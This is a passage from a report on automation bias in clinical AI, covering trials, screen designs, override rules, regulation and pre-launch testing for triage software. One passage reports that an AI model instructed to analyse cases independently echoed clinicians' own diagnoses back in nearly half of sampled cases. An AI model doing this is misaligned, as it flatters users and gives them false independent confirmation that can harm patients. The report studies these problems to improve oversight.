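Experts felt more confident in their answers with the model than without it, and those who felt more confident while using it tended to rely on it more. A department that asked staff to seek a second opinion only when they felt unsure could therefore miss some of the cases in which the software had influenced them most.

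### When the advice was right

When an experiment gives clinicians only wrong advice, any deference to it can look like a mistake. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite situation, in which doctors began with the wrong answer and the software was usually right.

Fifty American physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient in an outpatient clinic. The case is labelled chest pain in the study, although there is no mention of pain in the script. The patient felt oddly tired and slightly short of breath after a walk, and recovered within minutes. The patient's father had had a heart attack in his early sixties. The physicians also saw an ECG with subtle changes. They answered four multiple-choice questions about triage, risk and treatment, and could change each answer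 after seeing advice from GPT-4.

For triage, the reference answer was a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. At first, 6 of the 50 physicians (12%) chose it. Another 62% gave a daily low-dose aspirin and asked for a stress test within two or three days, while 26% gave the same aspirin and scheduled a return visit in a week. Every wrong answer was less urgent than the reference. Some physicians said the patient's recovery had reassured them.

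After seeing GPT-4's advice, physicians raised their average score across the four questions from 47% to 65% when the patient was a white man, and from 63% to 80% when she was a Black woman. Across both groups, that is about 35 more correct answers out of 200. Many of the gains were on the triage question. If a hospital trained its staff to distrust software, they could stick to their first judgement and miss these gains.

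The trial randomised the patient's race and sex, but not access to the advice. Every physician saw GPT-4's answer, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the case. The physicians also had to spot the ECG changes in an image, whereas GPT-4 received a text description of them. Goh and colleagues argue that this mattered little, because the patient's cardiac risk score would have been "moderate" with or without the ECG finding. The reference answer may be strict, given that 44 of 50 physicians chose something else.

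The advice also changed over time. GPT-4 consistently recommended the emergency department during the study in 2023, but by May 2024, newer versions of ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test within two or three days for the same case. The experiment did not test how physicians would respond to that answer, which would have confirmed the mistake of the 31 who had already chosen the stress test.

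Doctors do not always take good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another trial, in which 50 physicians scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but did not test either explanation.

Emergency doctors in Türkiye responded more readily to a simpler alert. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed 231 of them 20 chest X-rays, half with a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung). The doctors gave their own opinion, then saw the same X-ray with the software's marks and said whether they would order a CT scan. In the subtle cases, doctors first answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. After the software marked the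 pneumothorax, they said they would order a scan in 211 of these instances (62%) but not in the other 128.

All the software's output in this study was correct, so we cannot tell from the 62% whether the doctors would have resisted a false alert. The survey was also rough, and 30% of the paired answers were inconsistent with each other. However, the study illustrates a fairly safe way of following software, because a doctor who orders a scan after an alert will usually find out whether the alert was right. A nurse who accepts a low triage level, by contrast, may not learn that it was wrong until the patient deteriorates. The scan still costs money, exposes the patient to radiation and takes up time in the department.

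### Whether experience protects

Experience seems to help clinicians resist wrong advice, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The clearest result comes from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On half of the scans, the AI had marked a nonexistent aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 both with and without the AI.

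These numbers imply only three readers in each group, so one unusually steady expert could account for much of the difference. In the larger mammography experiment, when the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists did better than the others but still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly.

It is also unclear what the experienced radiologists did differently. They may have been better at recognising bad advice, or they may have paid less attention to all advice and relied on their own reading. The second possibility would explain why they scored about the same as the others when the suggestions were right. Unaided readings of the same mammograms would have helped to distinguish between the two.

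The pathology experiment has a similar ambiguity. Experts with more years in practice relied less on the model. Reliance fell by about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale from each experience group to the next, or 0.18 in total from under five years to more than fifteen. Only two of the 28 participants had worked for less than five years. The scale also includes movement towards both good and bad advice, so it can't show that experience improved judgement.

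A hospital department might reasonably give its newest nurses more support in questioning the software, but it would be unsafe to assume that senior nurses will catch every error the software makes.

### Error rates in the laboratory and in service

The experiments differ in how often the advice was wrong and in what the researchers compared it with.

| Experiment | How often the advice was wrong or biased | Compared with |
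|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms | Correct suggestions on other mammograms |
| Eye-tracking study | Deliberately high | The same cases without AI |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 3 of 6 assisted cases | Two other cases without AI |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases | Other physicians with unmodified suggestions |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors on about half of 20 images | The same images without AI |
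| Aneurysm study | 10 of 20 scans | The same scans without AI |

Researchers use high error rates because experiments with rare errors need many more participants. The 27 radiologists gave 324 ratings on mammograms with wrong suggestions. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong, each radiologist would have seen two such cases among the 40, and the researchers would have needed 162 radiologists to collect as many ratings.

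Overall accuracy depends heavily on how often the advice is wrong. With 12 wrong suggestions in 40, the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy works out at about 62%. If 5% of the suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had responded in the same way, it would have been about 77%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much total harm such a system would do in a screening service.

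Clinicians may become more or less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, depending on how often they have seen the system make mistakes. People tend to monitor a reliable system less closely, so radiologists who had seen a thousand correct suggestions might be more likely to follow the next wrong one. Participants in a laboratory study who notice several mistakes in half an hour may start to check everything. Experiments with high error rates can therefore overstate the total harm of a system and understate how readily staff accept a single error.

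*Augmentation or erosion?* objects that 12 errors in 40 far exceed the error rate of systems in clinical use. That objection may hold for mammography, but triage software can be wrong much more often. The Hong Kong language model with retrieval disagreed with experienced nurses in about a fifth of cases. In the earlier example of a risk model with a low threshold, 980 of 1,150 flags were false alarms. A triage nurse could therefore receive wrong advice as often as the radiologists did, although many of the errors would be needless escalations rather than missed emergencies.

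No patient was at risk in any of these experiments. Participants might check advice less when a mistake harms nobody, in which case the results overstate deference. They might also check more because they know that researchers are studying them. In the chest pain study, for example, a researcher observed the physicians in a video meeting. Having only one task might also make participants check more than triage nurses do at work, where few can give one patient their undivided attention.

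*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents in breast imaging, counts an answer as automation bias whenever it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This measure overstates the bias because it includes residents who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

### Familiar tasks and triage nurses

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) suggests that many experiments exaggerate automation bias by using unsuitable participants and tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. In five of the nine, the participants were online workers doing tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested people with relevant expertise on unfamiliar tasks,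 for example by asking medical students to label articles by topic.

Three studies that tested experts on their own kind of task found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found none had also used experts on realistic tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people without a reason to care do the minimum and accept whatever the software proposes. The studies also differed in subject, software and difficulty, so familiarity with the task may not explain the difference in results. The survey's three groups of studies that found bias add up to ten, although it gives the total as nine.

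The mammography experiment is a counterexample. Reading mammograms is real radiological work, yet many of the radiologists followed wrong suggestions, so professional expertise and a realistic task are evidently not enough to prevent the problem. The incentive explanation could still apply, because no woman's treatment depended on the radiologists' answers.

For triage nurses, the direction of the difference is hard to predict. A nurse knows her task well and has the patient in front of her, which should help her notice a wrong level, but she is also interrupted and may not have time to repeat an assessment. An eligibility assessor may have an hour with the applicant and know their home in detail, but will seldom learn whether the funding level was enough. Where the level is binding, noticing an error would not change the result, so an experiment could measure only whether the assessor notices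 it.

A useful experiment would have triage nurses assess actors playing patients at a simulated desk. Each nurse would record an urgency level for some patients before seeing the software's suggestion, and would assess others without the software. The researchers would need to include suggestions that are too urgent and suggestions that are not urgent enough, since a nurse who rejects the first kind may still accept the second. They would also need to have the phone ring and the queue grow, because interruptions and time pressure are much of what makes checking difficult.

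## Designing the human review: display, order of steps and power to override

When a nurse records an urgency level before seeing the software's suggestion, researchers can measure how much the suggestion changes her rating. A department can also use this step as a routine safeguard, because it makes her assess the patient before she has an answer to accept. Other safeguards change what the screen shows, how much time staff have or who may change a result. Many are still only proposals. *Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications* (Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues, 2024) suggests measures for both the design of decision support and its later use, but leaves measuring their effects to future research.

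### Deciding before seeing the result

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick judgement and makes people think a case through. Medicine used such steps before AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, mentions checklists, diagnostic time-outs and a requirement to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

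Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the main early test of such steps with AI advice. Their 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested answers, but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation and sometimes its stated confidence. Others had a forcing step: they decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

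| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those meals. Across all meals, the forcing steps made no real difference. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people with a forcing step chose correctly roughly 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those without one. People with a forcing step therefore seem to have used less of the AI's good advice as well as less of its bad advice.

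Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing steps, so their experiment cannot show that deciding first works better than a delay. The designs that reduced reliance on wrong suggestions were also the ones people liked and trusted less. This is a practical problem for hospitals because staff may work around a step they dislike.

A later trial with doctors found no overall advantage in deciding before seeing the AI's opinion. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 American physicians on written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% with ordinary resources and 82% after consulting the AI. The three-point gap between the final scores could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first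 scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

The AI's accuracy probably explains much of this. It scored 87% alone and the researchers planted no errors, so a design that led doctors to rely on it more would tend to raise their scores. Deciding first is meant to help when the AI is wrong, but this trial was not designed to test that. There was still some harm. Among the doctors who decided first, the score for diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 of 146 cases after they consulted the AI, though it rose in 52.

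The trial also revealed a problem specific to language models, which can repeat the user's own answer. Doctors who made their diagnoses before consulting the AI pasted them in with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently first, but its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. A triage nurse who enters level 4 could likewise get her own opinion back and mistake it for independent confirmation. To prevent this, the software should calculate its result before it receives the nurse's level, then hide the result until she has recorded her level.

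Deciding first may also make people defend their answer. Rosbach and colleagues report that pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their own initial assessments, whether or not the model was right. Where the software is much more accurate than the staff, the harm from this reluctance could outweigh the benefit of fewer commission errors.

### Showing uncertainty

A risk of 12% and a risk of 1.9% can both appear on a screen as "not urgent" if the threshold is high enough. Showing the percentage lets the nurse see how close the case was to the threshold, but many clinicians find percentages hard to use. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 qualitative studies of clinicians and machine-learning tools. In several, clinicians found that percentages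 helped them rank patients but were difficult to interpret for an individual. One emergency physician said that most colleagues ignored a sepsis score because "it has not proved helpful to what we do next".

One service in the review replaced its percentages with three visual risk tiers soon after launch. Clinicians found the tiers easier to act on and could pick out patients near a boundary who needed extra care. Tiers work less well if the screen doesn't show how close a patient is to the next tier. A display that clinicians prefer also does not necessarily prevent errors. In the meal experiment, stating the AI's confidence when it was unsure was no more effective than giving an explanation alone.

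A more drastic option is to hide doubtful results. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who treated written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three cases without AI and then six with it. For one group, the screen replaced the model's wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only conditions for which the model's prediction was wrong or, occasionally, was correct but deliberately hidden by the researchers.

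| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions removed nearly all the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The increase in missed treatments was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support in practice and 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups with confidence.

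The researchers knew the right answers, so they could hide every wrong prediction. Software in routine use can only estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it will still display some of them. At triage, a blank field could also reassure a nurse much as a low urgency level would. The screen could instead show an instruction, such as "No result: repeat the vital signs and choose a level", although that wording would need to be tested separately.

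### Showing the data and explaining the result

A nurse who sees only "low urgency" on the screen cannot tell whether the software has filled in any missing values. A line such as "oxygen saturation: not measured, normal value assumed" would show the nurse what to check. An eligibility screen could likewise list the answers that produced the funding level. An assessor might then notice that the form records a neighbour's help that has since stopped.

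The evidence for showing staff the data is mostly indirect, and they may open it without taking it in. A list of 40 inputs would also take too long to read at a triage desk. Showing only the few that are missing, old or close to a value that would change the result would help more.

An explanation also shows how the inputs led to the result. Staff could use it to recognise faulty reasoning, but only if they examine it each time. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people instead form a general opinion of how competent the system is, and treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. People who do this will defer more to software that provides explanations, even poor ones. This would account for the 8% in the meal experiment, where people saw an explanation with every wrong suggestion. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes the wider evidence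 as mixed, and cites a meta-analysis in which explanations had no significant effect on the joint performance of people and AI.

Explanations can also misrepresent the model. Many come from a second, simpler model that approximates the first one on cases similar to the one being explained. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a study that used this method to explain how three neural networks classified brain scans for Alzheimer's disease. All three were more than 82% accurate, but the explanations highlighted partly different brain regions for each network. A doctor who saw only one of these explanations might have taken it as a medical finding.

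A short explanation that staff can check at the bedside may be safer than a detailed one. If the system displays "Low urgency because breathing and skin colour are normal", a nurse can easily see the error when the patient is pale and breathless. A chart of 15 weighted factors may reflect the model more accurately, but it gives the nurse little to compare with the patient.

### Warnings about error

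A warning is easy to display and should make people check more carefully. Vicente and Matute tested this in three experiments, published in April 2026. Participants classified images of tissue for an invented disease by judging which of two cell colours was more common. They first classified 60 images with an AI's suggestions, then 25 without them. The AI was wrong on 10 of the 60, all with the same mix of colours.

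The first experiment compared two ways of stating the AI's accuracy, "20% wrong" and "80% correct", against giving no information. The other two used a general statement that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of image that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Information | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
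| 1 (175 students) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 adults) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| | None | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 adults) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | None | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" message helped most clearly in the second half of the AI-assisted images, when people given no information had begun to follow the AI more. The difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" could be due to chance, which weakens the advice to state error rates instead of accuracy. In the second experiment, the general warning roughly halved the errors.

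The third experiment repeated the second with more people, and the warning had almost no benefit while the AI was on. Warned participants still made eight times as many errors as people who never had AI. Vicente and Matute nevertheless conclude that the warning made people less likely to copy the AI's mistake later. They base this on the final phase, in which unwarned people did significantly worse than the group without AI, while warned people did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this later benefit remains uncertain.

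Lack of information about the AI's accuracy does not fully explain the errors. In the first experiment, people who had not received this information estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, but still followed many of its mistakes. They knew the AI made mistakes but did not apply this knowledge to individual images. A warning that appears with a particular case, for example because a measurement is missing, might work better than a general one at the start of a shift.

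The participants were not clinicians and the task was easy, so the effects could be larger or smaller in real triage. The warnings did not noticeably reduce accuracy when the AI was right, but Vicente and Matute cite research in which people who read a warning about bias trusted even a fair model less.

### Time and staff for review

Each safeguard takes time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who decided first spent an average of 688 seconds on a case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's opinion first. The difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions.

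A triage nurse would need far less time to tap a level. If this takes 15 seconds and a department sees 200 patients a day, the step takes 50 minutes of nursing time a day. A department that could not spare that time could require the step for one patient in ten, chosen at random. This would take five minutes a day and let managers continuously measure how often the software changes nurses' minds, but it would protect only those patients.

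The software may not free the time that staff need for review. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies that measured time and found no overall difference between working with a language model and without one. Working with a model was an estimated 0.4 minutes slower, with a confidence interval from about 4 minutes faster to 5 minutes slower. That range is too wide for planning triage. A hospital that cuts posts before measuring the saving may remove the staff it relies on to catch errors.

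### Override as a design

The department decides whether staff can override a result and, if so, who may do so, in which direction, what they must record and what happens after an override.

If only a doctor can change a patient's triage level, a nurse who notices the patient turning grey has to find a doctor first. Letting nurses change the level themselves removes this delay, but it also lets them lower a patient's urgency, perhaps under pressure from colleagues in a crowded department. It can therefore make sense to let nurses raise a patient's urgency but not lower it.

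Many systems require staff to give a reason when they disagree with a recommendation but not when they agree, which makes agreeing quicker. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people rejected fewer suggestions when they had to enter the correct figure themselves. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) proposes that clinicians explicitly confirm AI recommendations before these enter the record, and that disagreeing be easy. Requiring confirmation makes the effort of agreeing and disagreeing more equal, but on a busy shift staff can end up confirming without thinking.

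Recording the reason for an override is useful if it helps someone fix the system. A nurse could tap "looks worse than the measurements", "measurement missing or wrong" or "new information from family", and add a note later if necessary. If nurses repeatedly chose the first reason for older women with nausea, the developers would know to check how the system assesses that group. A compulsory free-text box is more likely to collect repeated entries of "clinical judgement", which don't show what needs fixing.

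An override should take effect at once if waiting could harm the patient, with any review afterwards. Counting each nurse's overrides pressures nurses to agree with the software. Reviewing a random sample of both overrides and acceptances, with names withheld at first, would put less pressure on them and detect both wrong overrides and wrong acceptances.

### Rules that treat the two directions differently

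A department that considers a missed emergency 50 times worse than a needless escalation has reason to make it easier to raise a patient's urgency than to lower it. It can let any nurse raise the urgency alone but require a second opinion to lower it. Similarly, software can approve coverage requests, with every refusal left to a clinician.

| Rule | What it guards against | Errors it leaves in place |
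|---|---|---|
| Staff may change a result in either direction | Errors that staff notice | Errors nobody notices, and patients whom staff wrongly move down |
| Staff may raise urgency alone but need a second opinion to lower it | A single nurse wrongly lowering a level | Wrong low levels that nobody notices, and needless high levels that nobody has time to challenge |
| Software may approve, but only a clinician may refuse | Refusals by software alone | Wrong approvals that nobody sees, and wrong refusals by clinicians |
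| Nobody on the front line may change a result | Inconsistent or favourable treatment by staff | All the software's errors, until an appeal or correction succeeds |

Australia's home-care algorithm is an example of the last rule.

The second-opinion rule can take a lot of time. In the earlier example of 10,000 visits, the model flagged 170 critically ill patients and raised 980 false alarms. Suppose nurses working alone would correctly downgrade all the false alarms but also wrongly downgrade 17 of the critically ill patients. If a colleague spends three minutes reviewing each downgrade and stops half of the mistakes, the rule takes about 50 hours and prevents eight or nine missed emergencies, which is roughly six hours for each one prevented. The rule does not help the 30 critically ill patients whom the model never flagged, unless a nurse notices them.

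The second opinion also has to be independent. A colleague who looks only at the screen will see the same measurements and may defer to the same score or to the first nurse, but one who goes to the patient can notice skin colour or confusion that neither the score nor the form captured.

Automating only approvals also changes the mix of requests that clinicians see. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, of which 200 do not meet its criteria. The software approves 600, including 15 that do not meet the criteria. Of the 400 requests left for clinicians, 185 (46%) do not qualify, compared with 20% of all requests. Clinicians who get used to refusing almost half of what they see may become suspicious of every request. If they wrongly refuse 5% of the 215 valid requests, about 11 patients lose care they were entitled to.

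### One patient, two screens

The 61-year-old woman from the earlier examples is having a heart attack without chest pain. She arrives tired, nauseated and breathless. The nurse enters her complaint, pulse and blood pressure but has not yet measured her oxygen saturation. The software wrongly rates her as low urgency.

| Step | Default screen | Redesigned screen |
|---|---|---|
| Missing saturation | Software assumes a normal value | Screen asks for a measurement before it gives a low level |
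| First level | Software fills in "low urgency" | Nurse records her own level |
| Disagreement | Nurse opens a form and types a reason | Both levels appear, and the more urgent one applies |
| Lowering the level | Nurse can do it alone | A second nurse must see the patient |
| Waiting | No further check until her turn | Nurse repeats the vital signs after 30 minutes |

On the default screen, the nurse sees "low urgency" before she has formed an opinion. She notices that the woman is pale and sweating, but the woman's measurements look normal and eight people are waiting, so the nurse presses "accept". The next chance to catch the error comes when the woman gets worse or a doctor sees her, which could be two hours later.

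The redesigned screen gives the nurse two chances to catch the software's mistake. First, it shows that the woman's oxygen saturation is missing. The nurse measures 94%, which is a little low but not low enough to change the software's result. Second, the nurse records her own triage level before she sees the software's suggestion. She has looked at the woman and thinks a heart problem is possible, so she records level 2. When the software then suggests a low urgency level, level 2 stays in force and she can order an ECG without writing anything.

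The size of the benefit depends on the nurses. Suppose that 100 such women arrive and that nurses on their own would recognise the urgency in 60. If they accept the software's wrong advice in 40% of those 60 cases, as in the earlier two-hospital example, 36 women still get a high level with the default screen. With the redesigned screen, all 60 do, provided that nurses make their first judgement as carefully as they would without software. They might be less careful if they come to see it as a formality before the real answer.

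The redesigned screen misses the other 40 at this stage because the nurse and the software agree on a low triage level, as they often will if developers trained the model on nurses' past levels. A rule that applies at every triage level, such as an early ECG for everyone over 50 with unexplained breathlessness, can help. Repeating the vital signs gives a last chance to catch them, but only if a nurse has time to do it.

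The redesign also introduces errors. If the woman had a stomach upset and the nurse chose level 2, she would stay at that level until a second nurse was free, even though the software had correctly rated her as low urgency. On a crowded evening she might occupy a monitored bay that someone else needed.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act lists several uses of AI in health services as high-risk, including triaging emergency patients, sorting emergency calls, and helping public authorities, or those acting for them, decide who is eligible for public healthcare services. After a postponement, the duties for these uses apply from 2 December 2027. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. A computerised Manchester flowchart could therefore fall outside the definition, even if nurses defer to the flowchart as much as they would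 to an AI system.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse a result. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that gave its triage nurses no way to change a triage level would struggle to meet that requirement.

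The Act sets no minimum time per case, order of steps or acceptable error rate. Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation does not define adequate human supervision. In their third experiment, a warning barely helped, so a similar one on the login page may do little to keep staff aware of automation bias. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* adds that the Act does not settle who is responsible when a clinician accepts advice without examining it properly.

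American law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it advises health professionals and lets them independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in guidance revised in January 2026. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly or analyses medical images or signals such as an ECG.

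The independent-review condition encourages developers to show the data and logic behind their software's advice. But it concerns what a professional could review, which may be quite different from what a nurse with a full waiting room actually reviews. The 2022 version of the guidance warned that automation bias increases when people must act urgently and have too little time to consider other information.

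### Whether a right to override changes behaviour

A right to override would let the home-care assessor correct a funding level she knows is unsafe, but by itself it changes little for staff who trust the software too much. Participants in the tissue experiments were all free to reject the AI's suggestions, but they still followed many wrong ones, even though the task was easy without help.

Staff who are free to override a system can also ignore good advice. Hildt describes a randomised trial in Copenhagen in which a machine-learning model analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. In earlier tests on recorded calls, the model had identified more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster. The dispatchers could agree with an alert, disagree with it or ignore it. They did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests with the alerts than without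 them.

Nobody has established why. The alerts came without explanations, many were false alarms, and the dispatchers may not have had enough training with the model. Requiring dispatchers to follow every alert would have used the model's better sensitivity, but also sent ambulances to patients who did not need them. A less drastic rule would have required them to ask one more question about the patient's breathing after each alert, but left the decision to them.

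Staff under pressure may avoid overriding the AI even when they have the right to. Vicente and Matute suggest that people sometimes follow AI against their own judgement because they fear being blamed if they contradict it and are wrong. Hospital records can strengthen that fear if the system logs an override under the nurse's name but an accepted triage level as the software's, because only the nurse who disagreed then appears to have made a decision. Logging both under the nurse's name would remove that difference.

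## Testing a system before it is used on patients

A hospital can find many of a triage model's faults before any patient depends on it. The easiest tests use old records, while later ones need live cases or nurses' time. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review about choosing drugs for an irregular heartbeat, gives an order of testing that also suits triage: tests on held-out records, tests in other places and periods, a silent trial, then studies with clinicians. In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases, but the staff who make the decisions don't see its output. The table adds a simulation before any nurse uses the system on a patient.

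| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out records from the same hospital | Whether the model works on patients it was not fitted to | Whether it works elsewhere or later |
| Records from another hospital or a later period | Whether it copes with different patients, staff and forms | Whether the inputs arrive in time at a live desk |
| Calibration and error rates by group | Whether it serves some patients worse than others | Precise error rates for small groups |
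| Silent trial | How often it is wrong on live cases | How staff respond to it |
| Simulation with planted errors | How often staff follow wrong advice | How often the software will be wrong, or what happens to patients |

### Old records

Developers usually set some patient records aside before they fit a model, then test the model on those records. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, call this internal validation, because the test patients come from the same population as the training patients. No patient should appear in both sets. If a man's first six visits are in the training set and his next six are in the test set, the model can score well on the later visits because it has already learned from the earlier ones.

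A good test result at one hospital applies only to that hospital's patients, forms and practices. Testing the model on another hospital's records and on later records from the same hospital helps to find the cause of a failure. A model that fails only at the second hospital may depend on something specific to the first, such as how its nurses word the chief complaint. Success at three hospitals doesn't guarantee success at a fourth, and Collins and colleagues write that there is "no such thing as a validated prediction model".

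The hospital can use the same records to check whether errors fall mainly on certain patients, but only if the records include enough of those patients. Suppose the model finds 170 of 200 critically ill patients overall, or 85%, but only 13 of the 20 who needed an interpreter, or 65%. With only 20 patients, the true sensitivity for that group could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, and the hospital would need roughly four times as many to halve that range. Checking calibration in the group takes even more patients, because the hospital has to compare predicted and observed risk at several levels.

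### Silent trials

A model can perform well on old records and still fail on live cases. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis in infants, a blockage that makes a kidney swell. Its AUC was initially 0.90 but fell to 0.50 when the researchers ran it silently on new patients, without using its predictions in their care. The infants' ages, the share of left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of cases tested silently.

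A silent trial also tests practical matters that old records don't show. The review of heart-rhythm drugs recommends measuring how often data are missing, how long the system takes, and how often it receives data on patients of a kind it was not built for. At a triage desk, for example, the blood pressure may reach the software five minutes after the nurse has chosen a level, yet in the old records it appears to have been available when the nurse made the choice.

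A silent trial has to last long enough to include enough serious cases. If 2% of a department's 200 daily visits involve critical illness, it sees about four such patients a day. It would need 50 days to collect 200 of them, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 85% to within about five percentage points. The hospital should also decide in advance who may look at the results and when. A researcher who sees a high-risk flag while the patient is still in the waiting room can hardly ignore it, but acting on it lets the system affect that patient's care, which a silent trial is meant to prevent.

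Vendors may use the term "silent trial" loosely. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals introduce and monitor AI, cites a 2026 study by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance for silent trials and wide variation in how researchers describe and report them. A hospital told that a product "passed a silent trial" should ask how many critically ill patients the trial included and who decided which answers were right.

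Hiding the output also makes it impossible to measure automation bias. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation in which radiologists could not see the software's results. The researchers correctly list the absence of automation bias as a safety advantage, but they could not learn from this evaluation how radiologists would react once they saw the results.

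### A simulation with planted errors

Of the tests in the table, only a simulation can measure automation bias before launch. A department might design one for 40 of its nurses as follows:

- Each nurse assesses 30 patients, played by actors or shown on video with their measurements. She sees 10 without the software and 20 with it.
- Of the 20 suggestions, 4 are wrong: 3 are too low and 1 is too high. The nurses know that the software can be wrong but not when.
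- The set includes six emergencies for the wrong low suggestions. Each nurse sees three of them with a wrong suggestion and the other three without the software, and the three change from nurse to nurse.
- Half of the nurses record a level before the suggestion appears and a final level afterwards. The other half see the suggestion at once, as they would on a default screen.

The test needs the second half because deciding before they see the system's suggestion may itself protect nurses from the error. A department that plans to show suggestions immediately has to test that screen and compare the results with the nurses' unaided assessments.

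Suppose the nurses recognise 72 of 120 emergencies (60%) without the software, but only 43 of 120 (36%) when it wrongly suggests low urgency. The difference is 24 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The real margin is somewhat wider because answers from the same nurse tend to be similar.

The department should write a stopping rule before the test begins. After 20 nurses, it would have 60 assessments of each kind. If nurses had recognised 36 of the 60 emergencies unaided but 20 or fewer with wrong suggestions, it could stop and redesign the screen, because a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The remaining 20 nurses, who would not have seen the cases, could then test the new version. A small gap would not justify stopping early, because the margin of error would still be more than 15 percentage points.

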